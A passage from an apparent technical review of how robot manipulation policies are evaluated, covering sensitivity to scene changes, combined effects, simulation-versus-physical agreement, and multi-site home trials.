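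The researchers used the same patterned paper for the backgrounds and the table, so the pattern alone can't explain why it did so much more harm on the table. One likely reason is that the training data had many backgrounds but only three tables. It also had only one camera angle. The ranking therefore partly reflects which features already varied in the demonstrations. In simulation, increasing the number of training environments from 5 to 100 reduced the largest fall from about 40 percentage points to under 10.

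Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, changed 14 features across 20 simulated tasks and got a somewhat different ranking. Object colour, lighting and distractors reduced performance most. Camera position mattered for policies that work from flat images but had little effect on two policies that first use depth cameras to build a three-dimensional model of the scene. When one of these two was tested on a physical robot, changing the colour of the handled object cut the success rate by 82.6 per cent, while changing its size slightly raised it. That policy had learned from five demonstrations per task, without pretraining on real images, so a VLA may be less sensitive to colour.

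### Which features hurt most

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs, some of them variants of the same model, on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Six succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in the original scenes. Changing either the camera position or the arm's starting pose lowered success by about 60 percentage points on average.

*Ego Guidance* (2026) reports one of the newest physical tests, in which π0.5 moved a cucumber and handed over a flower, ten times each per condition. The table compares the declines in percentage points across the three studies.

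| Feature changed | Xie and colleagues, physical robot | Fei and colleagues, average of ten simulated VLAs | *Ego Guidance*, π0.5 on a physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 46 | 62 | – |
| Arm's starting pose | – | 60 | – |
| Table surface | 39 | 23 (with walls and floor) | 45 |
| Background behind the table | 3 | – | – |
| Lighting | 8 | 30 | 30 |
| Extra objects | 11 | 30 (or target moved) | 55 |
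| Image noise or blur | – | 40 | – |
| Wording of the instruction | – | 25 | – |

Moving the camera is one of the changes that most reduce success wherever policies work from ordinary images, and this has remained true as policies have improved. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports a policy that succeeds in 98.3 per cent of LIBERO-Plus scenes with altered lighting and 93.3 per cent with altered backgrounds, but only 69.7 per cent with altered cameras and 66.0 per cent with altered starting poses.

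*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to organise such results. A change is visual if it alters the camera image, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. One change can be of several kinds. New wall paint is only visual, and asking for "the orange object" instead of "the carrot" is only semantic, but a higher counter is both visual and behavioural. The taxonomy includes 22 types of change within these groups.

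Gao and colleagues tested three open VLAs on 13 of these types in 885 physical trials. The policies generally performed better under purely visual changes than under changes that required new movements, but camera position was again an exception. They therefore advise researchers to give lower priority to purely visual changes other than camera position. Training one model on a larger pool of data from many robots raised its average success on changes that were both visual and behavioural from 22 to 48 per cent. It did not significantly improve success with new camera positions or new object shapes, so a company can't assume that pooled data will make up for every kind of variation missing from its own site.

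Camera position also seems to require more variety than other visual features. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025) trained policies on demonstrations together with still images of scenes from several angles. When the image set grew from 100 environments to 10,000, the success rate from new camera positions rose from 27% to 43%, or about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase. With 10,000 environments, increasing the number of images of each state from 5 to 20 raised the success rate from 38% to 48%. Still images don't require the robot to move, so a training centre can collect them far more cheaply than demonstrations.

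A policy can fail abruptly when its camera moves. In physical tests reported in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained in the standard way succeeded in 80 of 90 trials from the three camera positions in its training data. When the camera was higher and angled more steeply down, the policy failed all ten attempts at one task. With training that encouraged the same movement from different views, it succeeded in four of ten.

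### Why the rankings differ

The effect of distractors differs across the table's three columns, partly because the testers used different objects. In *Ego Guidance*, the distractors resembled the target, with a carrot beside the cucumber and extra flowers beside the flower. Fei and colleagues drew theirs from a pool of 416 objects, and several of their policies did almost as well with this clutter as without it. Moving the target lowered performance much more. A training site should therefore include objects that look like the target and vary the target's position, neither of which can be measured by counting the objects on the counter.

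"Background" also means different things in different studies. It is the view behind the table in Xie and colleagues' study, the walls, floors and work surfaces in LIBERO-Plus, and a checked tablecloth in *Ego Guidance*. The tablecloth result agrees well with the 39-point fall that Xie and colleagues found for table surfaces.

A wrist camera can also help a policy cope with changes to the scene. In LIBERO-Plus, one model with a wrist camera lost 37 points from camera changes, while a version without one lost 79. The changes affected the camera that watches the robot from outside, so the wrist camera's view stayed much the same. The wrist camera also helped when the lighting changed. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of trials.

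A more basic problem is that different kinds of change have no common scale of size. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera up to twice as far away and rotates its position by 15 to 75 degrees, but nobody can say how much darker a room must be for the change to be equally large. *RoboSeed* (2026), which reports a policy with 96.75 per cent success on LIBERO and 80.03 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, warns that the categories differ in difficulty and that comparing them does not establish causes. A company needs to know how much the success rate falls under changes as large as those in its customers' homes, so someone has to measure the changes in those homes first.

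Small samples add uncertainty. π0.5 succeeded in seven of ten cucumber trials with altered lighting, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 35 to 93 per cent.

### Memorised scenes and harder scenes

A large fall in success rate can mean that the policy memorised the training scene, for example by always reaching to the same spot. It can also mean that the altered scene is harder for any policy, as when a new camera angle hides the handle of a cup. More varied training should fix memorisation, but a harder scene may require a different camera or gripper.

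*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested directly for memorisation. Standard LIBERO tests use the same objects and instructions as the training data, with only tiny shifts in position. The researchers told a policy to pick up a bottle of salad dressing, then replaced the bottle with a tin of soup, and the policy picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot still went for the salad dressing. A policy that relied on the image and the instruction would not have made these movements, so the difficulty of the new scene can't explain them.

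Moving the objects had similar results. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0, two widely used VLAs, fell from over 90 per cent to zero once the displacement passed 0.2 units in the simulator. π0.5 tolerated about twice that distance. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports a physical version of this test, as part of 200 trials with π0.5 and one other policy. Putting a distractor in the target's usual position caused severe failures, so the problem is not limited to simulation.

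For most features, the practical control is to train the policy on altered scenes and test it again. Pumacay and colleagues did this for one policy, applying all their changes at once. The policy succeeded in 34.5 per cent of trials in the original scenes and 6.4 per cent in the altered ones. Training on altered scenes recovered 21.1 of the 28.1 points lost, or three quarters. The other 7 points may be missing because the altered scenes are harder, or because the policy needed more than the 100 demonstrations per task that it received.

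Fei and colleagues provide a more informative control because they varied only some features in training. They added over 20,000 demonstrations with new cameras, lighting, surfaces, distractors, wording and image noise, but did not vary the arm's starting pose. Success with altered cameras rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, which means nearly all of the loss came from narrow training. Success with altered starting poses rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent, so the gain with cameras can't be mainly due to the larger quantity of data.

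The 66 per cent success rate in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* shows that many of the starting poses are not too hard. The policy tested there expresses its movements in a local frame that depends on what the robot currently observes, instead of in fixed room coordinates. A scene is manageable if any other policy succeeds in it, or if a person succeeds by steering the same robot through the same cameras.

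A small drop in success also needs a control experiment to explain it. In LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instruction lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger models tested, by only 16 points. Fei and colleagues then gave the model blank instructions, and its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, it usually fetched the original one. Rewording had a small effect because the instruction had little influence on the model's movements, so the small drop is not evidence of a good grasp of language.

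### When several features change together

The main objection to these experiments is that a real room always differs from a training room in more than one way. How well the results predict a policy's performance in an unfamiliar kitchen depends on how the effects of the individual changes combine.

Suppose a policy's success rate is r₀ in the original scene, r₁ with one change and r₂ with another. If the easier change has no further effect once the harder one is present, the success rate with both changes will be the lower of r₁ and r₂. If each change removes a fixed share of successes, it will be r₁ × r₂ / r₀. If the two drops add together, it will be r₁ + r₂ − r₀.

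Xie and colleagues found support for the first possibility in simulation. In 16 of 21 pairs of changes, success with both changes was within 6 per cent of success with the harder one alone. Their physical results also seem consistent with it, but a few dozen trials are too few to rule out that the effects multiply. Success was 52.8 per cent with a new table surface alone, 55.6 per cent with a new surface and background, and 50.0 per cent with a new surface and distractors. If the effects multiplied, the expected rates for the two pairs would be 51 and 46 per cent.

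Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials of OpenVLA-OFT for each pair and found larger combined effects. The predictions below use the model's 97.1 per cent success rate in the original scenes.

| Features changed | Measured success | Harder change alone | Effects multiply | Falls add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 38% | 57% | 51% | 46% |
| Lighting and image noise | 54% | 72% | 60% | 57% |
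| Layout and starting pose | 24% | 39% | 29% | 14% |
| Camera and starting pose | 19% | 39% | 23% | Below 0 |

In all 15 pairs, the measured rate was lower than the rate predicted by multiplication, by nearly seven points on average. In their own test, the researchers found a significant interaction in 12 of the pairs. Adding the drops gave a closer prediction on average, but it was off by as much as 20 points for a single pair.

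Differences in training may explain the conflict. Xie and colleagues' simulated policies learned in environments that varied every feature at once, while OpenVLA-OFT learned from scenes that barely varied. If so, policies trained at a site that varies its features together will be less affected by changes to those features, whether the changes occur together or separately. Nobody seems to have tested this by training the same policy both ways.

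Even multiplying the effects of single changes overestimates how often a policy trained in unvaried scenes will succeed when those changes occur together. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds at least 57 per cent of the time after any single change of layout, background, lighting or camera. Multiplying the four effects gives about 32 per cent, and the results for pairs suggest that the true figure would be lower. *THE COLOSSEUM* found that policies lost at least 75 per cent of their successes when all its changes occurred together. A company can therefore use single-feature results to choose what to vary in training, but not to predict a success rate in homes.

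Weak combinations are also hard to repair. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested physical robots across combinations of factors such as camera position and table height, then added demonstrations where the policies had failed. Most combinations did not improve, and some got worse. In one task, most of the new demonstrations came from one table height, but performance rose much more at another. A training centre needs to retest the whole range after adding data, including the combinations that worked before.

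### A results table as a specification for a training site

The version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues retrained succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time in the original scenes. The middle columns show its success rate in altered scenes before and after the varied training. The last column lists the instructions that a company planning a training site for this model could draw from those results.

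| Feature | Before | After | What the site should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% (not varied) | Start demonstrations from many poses |
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% | Record from many heights and angles |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% (distractors only) | Move the targets and add similar-looking objects |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | Blur recorded images by computer |
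| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | Ask for different objects in the same scene |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | Use a few surfaces |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | Use a few settings |

The company should spend first on the top three rows, none of which requires another building. Staff can change the starting pose, the camera and the layout between demonstrations in a single kitchen. Repainting the walls would do little to improve this policy.

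The order also depends on how often each change occurs in the target settings. If a knocked camera affects one job in 20, its 42-point fall lowers the average by about two points. If unfamiliar lighting affects every job, its five-point fall lowers the average by five. A manufacturer can make knocks rarer by fixing the camera rigidly to the robot, but the view will still change with the height of the counter and where the robot stops.

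The site can hold some features nearly fixed for training, but its tests must still vary them, because the small falls reported in the table come from simulated light and surfaces. The specification also omits anything that LIBERO-Plus did not change, such as counter height. Xie and colleagues found in simulation that new table positions, including new heights, were about as hard as new table surfaces.

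Finally, the specification applies to one policy. A site built for OpenVLA-OFT would have only a few surfaces, but WorldVLA, another model in the same study, lost 65 points when the background changed. The site would therefore leave out some of the variety that WorldVLA needs most.

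## Comparisons of simulation with physical trials

Much of the evidence on single features comes from simulation. A simulator stands in for a physical room, much as a mock kitchen stands in for customers' homes. In both cases we want to know what an 80 per cent success rate in the stand-in implies about the place it represents. There is little evidence for mock rooms, since π0.5's test in real homes covered three homes and one policy. There is much more for simulators, because researchers often run the same policies in simulation and in physical rooms and compare the scores. They call the difference the sim-to-real gap.

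Unlike a simulator, a mock kitchen has real friction and light, so some simulation errors can't occur there. But the studies show that a stand-in can be accurate in one respect and inaccurate in another, and this applies to mock kitchens too.

### Two measures of agreement

Most of these studies report a Pearson correlation. Let x_i be the simulated success rate of policy i and y_i its physical success rate, with averages x̄ and ȳ. The correlation is

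r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope and height.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly a simulator misorders policies. For each pair, the violation is zero if the two policies rank in the same order in simulation and on the physical robot. Otherwise it is the difference between their physical success rates, so swapping two nearly equal policies produces only a small violation. The MMRV is the average of each policy's largest violation, and the best possible score is zero.

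Suppose three policies have these results (the numbers are invented):

| Policy | Simulated success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 40% |
| C | 70% | 20% |

The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, but every simulated score is wrong by 30 to 50 percentage points. Someone could therefore use the simulator to pick the best policy, but not to promise customers a 90 per cent success rate.

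If the simulated score for B were 65 per cent instead, the simulator would rank C above B. Their physical rates differ by 20 points, so B and C would each have a worst violation of 0.20 and A would have none. The MMRV would be (0 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 3, or about 0.13.

### An early test in six homes

In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet and colleagues (2022) sent a wheeled robot into six unfamiliar homes to find household objects. One of their policies was end-to-end: a single neural network turned camera images directly into movements. This policy was trained in simulation, and it succeeded 77 per cent of the time there but 23 per cent of the time in the homes.

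A modular system succeeded 90 per cent of the time in the same homes. One part recognised objects in the images and marked them on a map, another used the map to choose where to look next, and a conventional planner drove the robot there. The researchers attribute the end-to-end policy's fall to the difference between simulated and real images. This difference had little effect on the part that chose where to look, because a map of a simulated flat looks much like a map of a real one.

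How well a stand-in predicts real performance depends on both the policy and the stand-in. A mock flat with unusual wallpaper might give accurate results for a robot that works from a map but misleading results for one that uses raw images.

### Domain randomization

The standard remedy for such differences is domain randomization. Engineers randomly change the simulator's settings, such as colours, lighting, camera position and friction, from one run to the next. They hope that a policy that can handle thousands of variations will also handle a real room. In the notation used earlier, this makes p, the mix of situations in training, broad enough to cover q, the mix in the target settings. Engineers can also randomize a test, so that a policy can't score well by memorising one scene. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of simulated tests that can vary the appearance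 of the scene, the task (objects, positions and instructions) and the robot itself (gripper, cameras and table height). The best policy's overall success rate fell from 53.9 per cent in conditions like those in training to 34.3 per cent in the randomized ones. But randomization covers only the features that somebody thought to vary and that the simulator can represent. For example, varying the colours of rigid, dry cups will not prepare a policy for a wet paper cup.

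### Agreement about rankings

Some recent simulators rank policies in nearly the same order as physical trials do. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and tested released policies in them without further training. They compared the simulated scores for picking up a named object with 752 physical trials from RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories test the same policies. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the rank correlation was 0.98.

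The correlation is encouraging for anyone who tests in simulation, because the simulated scenes were not copies of the rooms where the physical trials took place. Variety in the scenes may partly make up for the mismatch. But each policy contributes only one point to the correlation, however many trials it went through, so 752 trials are much weaker evidence than 752 policies would be. The scoring also differed, since the simulator counted a trial as a success if the object rose by at least a centimetre, while the physical scores gave credit for partial success. The correlation therefore concerns the order and spacing of the policies, and can't show that a simulated success rate of 60 per cent means 60 per cent on a real table. Kim and colleagues had fewer physical trials for opening and closing things, and those correlations were positive but less certain.

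Test conditions can also change how policies compare. In one simulated comparison, π0.5 beat the older π0 by 14 percentage points. When Kim and colleagues reworded the instruction with verbs common in the training data, the gap shrank to about one point. A company that tests only one wording could conclude that the newer policy handles objects much better, when most of the difference comes from how it handles language.

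Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, made a closer comparison using a cheap 3D-printed arm. The simulator was a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of one physical set-up. Hickok ran five systems on the same 45 arrangements of objects in the twin and on the physical arm. Four were policies fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, planned the work and used one of those policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

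| System | Simulated success | Physical success | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The order is the same in both columns, as in the invented example, so the MMRV is 0. The Pearson correlation is 0.90. A random ordering of five systems would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching, so the agreement is unlikely to be pure chance. The exact match is still partly luck, because the last two systems differ by only one success in 45 physical trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the MMRV runs from 0 to 0.169.

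Simulation also predicts the gaps between systems less well than their ranking. π0.5 leads MolmoAct2 by 25 points in simulation but by only two on the physical arm, while Galaxea 0.5's lead over GR00T grows from 11 points in simulation to 29 on the arm. A buyer needs to know the size of these gaps to judge whether a better policy is worth a higher price.

Simulation can also show which conditions are hard. In a separate experiment, Hickok trained one version of a policy on physical demonstrations and another on simulated ones, then tested each in the setting where it was trained. Across 15 combinations of task and object type, their success rates had a correlation of 0.86. The two versions also failed for similar reasons. With familiar objects, both mostly failed by putting the object down in the wrong place. With unfamiliar kinds of object, they mostly failed to choose the right object or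 to grasp it.

Single trials were much less predictable. Matched trials had the same outcome 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 49 per cent expected by chance at those success rates. Similarly, tests in a mock kitchen might show that cluttered counters cause problems, but not which customers will have them.

### Too optimistic or too pessimistic

All five systems in the table did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 points. Of the matched trials that came out differently, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the physical arm. Much of the gap arose because several tasks required the robot to put objects in a plastic bin without moving it more than half an inch, and the real bin was much lighter than the simulated one. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated trials and three of the nine physical ones. Hickok had also shrunk many of the larger objects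 in simulation to 70 to 90 per cent of their real size.

A mock kitchen can have the same kind of fault. If its bin is full and heavy but a customer's is empty, a robot that bumps into bins will pass in the mock kitchen and fail in the customer's. Testers would probably not think to list the bin's weight as a feature of the room until they saw the failures.

Some simulators underestimate physical success rates, although Hickok advises readers to treat simulated rates as an upper bound. *GSWorld* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) combined a physics engine with realistic images made by Gaussian splatting, which turns photographs of a scene into a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can view from any angle. It tested two types of policy, ACT and π0, trained on physical demonstrations. On four tasks, ACT averaged 41 per cent success in simulation and 50 per cent on the robot, while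 π0 averaged 43.5 and 55 per cent. The simulated score was lower for both policies on every task.

When the researchers trained policies in the simulator instead, the average error changed direction. This suggests that the direction depends on where a policy learned:

| Policies | Source of demonstrations | Simulated score | Physical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, ACT | Physical robot | 41% | 50% |
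| Jiang and colleagues, π0 | Physical robot | 43.5% | 55% |
| Jiang and colleagues, after five rounds of training | Simulator | 75% | 64% |
| Hickok, average of the four learned policies | Simulator | 49% | 28% |

In each row, the score is higher in the kind of place that supplied the demonstrations. This is unsurprising, because a policy fits the images and forces it learned from, and small differences elsewhere will mostly hurt it. But the evidence is limited. Jiang and colleagues ran only ten physical trials per policy on each task, with half credit for partial success. In another study, an error like the one with Hickok's bin could outweigh the effect.

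If the pattern also holds for rooms, a mock flat that supplied no training data is a fairer test than one that did. It could even be too harsh a test if the company trained the policy in customers' homes and the flat is unlike any of them.

### Mistakes that the robot can't undo

X Square Robot copied eight of its physical test tasks in simulation and tuned the simulated arms until their paths matched the real ones to within millimetres. It then ran one policy, trained only on physical demonstrations, on both versions of the tasks. On five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, the correlation between simulated and physical success rates was 0.96. Adding three tasks that need precision lowered it to 0.74. These correlations, over five and eight points, show how well the simulator predicts which tasks one policy will do well on, but not whether it would rank several policies correctly.

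Two tasks show why precision matters. In one, the robot had to put a spoon in a bowl. The policy succeeded in all the physical trials and 80 per cent of the simulated ones. The physical robot usually picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated robot might need ten tries. The success rate hid most of this gap because a missed spoon stays on the table and the robot can try again.

The other task was to put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf. The policy succeeded in 70 per cent of the physical trials and none of the simulated ones. In simulation the robot also made several attempts, but a failed attempt could fold the legs of the glasses, and the policy couldn't handle folded glasses. A slight loss of accuracy had hardly any effect on the final result unless it caused irreversible mistakes, which made the policy fail.

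Household tasks differ in the same way. A robot that is slightly less accurate in a customer's kitchen may still get all the spoons into the drawer, only more slowly, but succeed far less often with eggs. A company could detect this risk before release by recording how many attempts the robot makes in a mock kitchen, as well as whether it eventually succeeds. If the robot often needs three tries there, its success rate depends on being able to retry, and the company should be cautious about tasks where a first mistake can't be undone.

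### Safety

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures safety separately from task success. Its simulator checks every moment of a trial against written rules, for instance that the robot must not topple a glass or must put the lid on a container before moving it. Policies that the researchers had fine-tuned broke a rule in 6 to 21 per cent of their successful trials. Two of the policies completed almost the same share of tasks (32.0 and 31.8 per cent), but one broke a rule in about 24 per cent of trials and the other in 17.5 per cent.

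The researchers then ran the three strongest policies in simulation and on a physical arm. They used twelve matched combinations of policy, task and conditions, and ran each combination 30 times in simulation and 30 times on the arm.

| Measure | Correlation between simulation and physical trials |
|---|---|
| Task completed | 0.91 |
| Task completed without breaking a rule | 0.88 |
| Any rule broken | 0.09 |

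Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. Simulation did rank the three policies correctly by how often they completed the task safely, but that measure rises with skill as well as with safety. For the rate of broken rules alone, only two of the six orderings found in simulation held on the physical arm. The same types of accident occurred in both settings. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer both in simulation and on the physical arm.

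Some of the disagreement may come from how the trials were judged and set up. A program judged the simulated trials from exact positions and contacts, while a person judged the physical ones by eye, and the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones. Rule-breaking also depends on details of contact, such as how easily a glass tips, which a simulator may get wrong even when it reproduces the overall task accurately.

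A company with a mock home should use it to discover what kinds of accident happen, but be wary of quoting how often they happen. It should also check that a low accident rate doesn't come from inaction. Policies without fine-tuning broke no rule in 78 to 83 per cent of simulated trials, but they completed almost none of the tasks, and in many trials they never touched an object.

### Choosing a policy and deciding to release one

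Engineers constantly choose between policies during development, and a simulator that ranks policies correctly is good enough for this even if its predicted success rates are wrong. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, tested versions of the same policies saved at different stages of training, on tasks such as packing a plush toy in a box and threading a rope through a clip. To simulate each object, they estimated how it stretches and bends from a video of a person handling it. Versions that did better in simulation generally did better on the physical robot, so engineers could use the simulator to decide which to keep. A standard simulator, tested on the rope task and a block-pushing task, predicted physical success much less well.

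Hickok's simulation ranked the five systems in the correct order, but a company deciding whether to release a system also needs to know how often it will succeed. Suppose the company releases any system that succeeds at least half the time. It would release three of the five based on the simulated scores, but only two based on the physical scores. The third, GR00T N1.7, succeeded in 56 per cent of simulated trials but only 24 per cent of physical ones.

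Correcting simulated success rates by fitting a line through past results can go badly wrong with so few policies. A straight line fitted to the top four systems in Hickok's table predicts a success rate of about minus 15 per cent for MolmoAct2 on the physical arm, where its actual rate was 16 per cent. Statistical methods that combine simulated and physical trials are a more careful way to do this, but they still need some physical trials of the policy being evaluated.

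As with the kitchen counters in the theory section, running more trials in a stand-in doesn't make it more like the real setting. Galaxea 0.5 scored 60.8 per cent on Hickok's full set of 916 simulated episodes, with a margin of about three points either way. Its physical score of 53 per cent comes from only 45 trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 67 per cent. The simulated figure is more precise, but it only measures success in the simulator.

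A simulator that ranks some policies well may not do so for others. SIMPLER, the 2024 project that introduced the MMRV, showed that a carefully matched simulator could rank policies trained on physical robots. Hickok cites a later study with five policies and 1,115 new physical trials in which SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the physical one. In another study that Hickok cites, the correlation was 0.90 with carefully built copies of the objects and scene and 0.51 with a default reconstruction. Each correlation comes from particular policies, tasks and rooms, and may not hold for others. If a company has found that scores in its mock flat predict success in homes, it should check again when it changes the robot's gripper or adopts a new type of policy.

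### Learned world models

A newer kind of simulator, called a world model, is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will show after each movement, so engineers don't have to build the room or its physics by hand. To test a policy, they give it an image, feed its chosen movement to the world model, and return the predicted image to the policy, repeating this until the task ends. Google DeepMind has evaluated its Gemini Robotics policies this way, using its video model Veo.

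With a world model, engineers could in principle test a policy in any room they have a photograph of. But according to research that Hickok cites, released world models often predict success for movements that in fact failed. If nearly all the training recordings show a gripper closing on a cup and the cup rising, the model may learn to show the cup rising even when the gripper has missed it.

A model that misses failures is particularly harmful for a release decision, because the test is supposed to reveal them. It might still rank policies correctly if it misses the same share of every policy's failures. A simple check is to replay failed physical trials in the model and count how often it predicts failure.

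### Simulated homes and real ones

RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K are both simulations, and Kim and colleagues include them in a comparison of simulation frameworks. People often cite the 89.4 per cent success rate on RLBench and the 12.4 per cent rate on BEHAVIOR-1K as evidence that robots succeed in the laboratory and fail in the home, but the difference is between two simulators. RLBench has one scene and 28 objects. BEHAVIOR-1K has 50 scenes, more than 9,000 objects and 1,000 household activities, and its tasks require the robot to move around as well as handle objects.

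The gap between the two figures therefore mostly reflects how much harder the second set of tasks is. It would exist even if simulation predicted physical performance perfectly, and it does not measure how performance changes when a robot leaves a laboratory. BEHAVIOR scores also depend on how they are calculated. The winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge scored about 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished tasks.

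Most of the physical trials in this section also took place in a laboratory. Hickok used one real environment with fixed lighting and cameras, and X Square Robot used a green-screen booth. Their results compare simulation with a curated site, not with customers' homes. Even if simulated scores agree well with laboratory scores, and laboratory scores with scores in homes, simulation may not predict performance in homes well. If both correlations are 0.9, the correlation between simulation and homes could still be as low as 0.62 (0.9 × 0.9 − (1 − 0.9²)). A company that wants to use a simulator to predict performance in homes should compare it directly with trials in homes.

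## The same policy tested at many real sites

Trials in homes are slow because someone has to take the robot to each home and set it up. But researchers have tested several systems in many places without retraining them for each one. If the places and tasks were a fair sample of those the robot will meet after release, such a test would directly estimate its success rate there, without needing the two conditions in the theory section. None of the studies below used such a sample, so their results depend a lot on how the researchers chose the places and tasks.

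### Ten homes, before and after tidying

Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024), in *OK-Robot*, took a wheeled robot with one arm into ten homes in New York and had it move household objects, such as a shampoo bottle. The system combined existing models for recognising objects and choosing grasps with a conventional route planner, and needed no training in the homes. Someone first filmed the room with a phone, and the software made a map from the video. The researchers then picked 10 to 20 objects already in the room that would fit in the gripper.

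The robot succeeded in 58.5 per cent of 171 attempts. The researchers tidied the homes in two rounds, testing again after each, and the success rate rose to 82.4 per cent. Failures to find or reach the object fell from 15 to 4 per cent, and failures to pick it up from 25 to 13 per cent.

Tidying alone doesn't explain this rise. Besides clearing clutter, Liu and colleagues moved objects within the arm's reach, improved the wording of requests and left out objects that were ambiguous, slippery, transparent or too large. Their trial lists for the first three homes show how much the choice of objects matters. Before any tidying, the robot succeeded with 30 of 50 objects (60 per cent). The next round left out 14 of these, including 12 with which the robot had failed. Of the 36 objects that remained, the robot had succeeded with 28 before tidying and succeeded with 27 (75 per cent) after the first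 tidying.

So the choice of objects can explain all of the first rise in those three homes. Tidying may still have helped a little. Some of the 28 early successes were probably lucky, so we would expect a slightly lower score on a second attempt if nothing else changed.

A company that furnishes a mock home makes both kinds of change, since it keeps the counters clear and stocks objects that its robot can hold. Its staff may also learn which requests work. In one of the New York homes, the system couldn't find a can described as the "orange soda can" but found it when it was described as the "metallic golden beverage can". The 24-point rise gives a rough idea of how much such changes can help together. The homes belonged to the researchers' friends and colleagues, so even the lower figure may not be typical of homes in general.

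### Single actions in 25 new settings

In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) trained five policies, one each for opening doors, opening drawers, pulling out tissues, picking up bags and standing fallen bottles upright. Most of the policies learned from about 1,000 demonstrations recorded in about 40 places. The researchers tested each policy ten times in each of five new settings. The average success rate was 74.4 per cent without retries. It rose to 90 per cent when a language model checked the result and the robot could try again, and the worst setting still had six successes out of ten.

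The 25 settings were less varied than 25 homes would be. Some were unfamiliar kitchens, but the researchers also tested on furniture they had bought online. For three of the five tasks, a new setting was mainly a new object, such as a paper bag from a different shop. The robot always started facing its target and within reach of it. The tests also left out doors with round knobs, which the gripper can't turn. These choices are reasonable for studying a single action, but the 90 per cent figure doesn't apply to cupboards with round knobs.

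Some failures made a retry impossible, such as when the robot knocked a bottle off the table or picked up the tissue box along with the tissue. About half of the remaining errors occurred because the language model classified a failure as a success.

Cui and colleagues, who developed this approach further, also checked whether the results depended on who ran the test. They sent their policy for picking up objects to outside teams at the robot maker Hello Robot, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the research institute Ai2, whose results broadly matched their own. Across four types of robot arm, the success rate ranged from 70 to 83 per cent. Three of the four arms stayed in one fixed setting, so these tests are better evidence about changes of robot and operator than about changes of room.

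### Blind comparisons at seven universities

If one policy is tested in a tidy office and another in a crowded kitchen, their success rates reflect the rooms as well as the policies. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by testing policies in pairs in the same scene, which keeps each comparison fair even if every pair gets a different scene. An evaluator at one of seven universities arranges a scene and writes an instruction. A central server picks two policies without revealing which they are. The evaluator runs one after the other from the same starting conditions, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, and says which was better.

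The evaluators made 612 blind comparisons between pairs of policies, drawn from seven that all ran on the same type of robot. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on the task in each comparison, for a total of 4,284 runs (612 × 7), and used the average progress scores to produce a reference ranking. The ranking from the blind comparisons was closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test, which gave each policy 44 runs on 17 fixed tasks in a narrower set of environments.

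The check is somewhat biased towards the new method. The reference used the same scenes and tasks as the blind comparisons, and two of every seven of its runs came from those comparisons. The conventional test used other tasks, so it would probably have agreed less with the reference even if it predicted performance in a third set of places just as well. The result still supports spreading a fixed number of trials over more scenes and tasks.

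Many of these scenes were also curated in the sense used here. The robot often stayed in the same place while evaluators changed the lighting, tablecloth, camera angle and objects. Seven teams arranging scenes independently should produce more variety than one team would, but a rearranged university laboratory still differs from a customer's home.

### 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites

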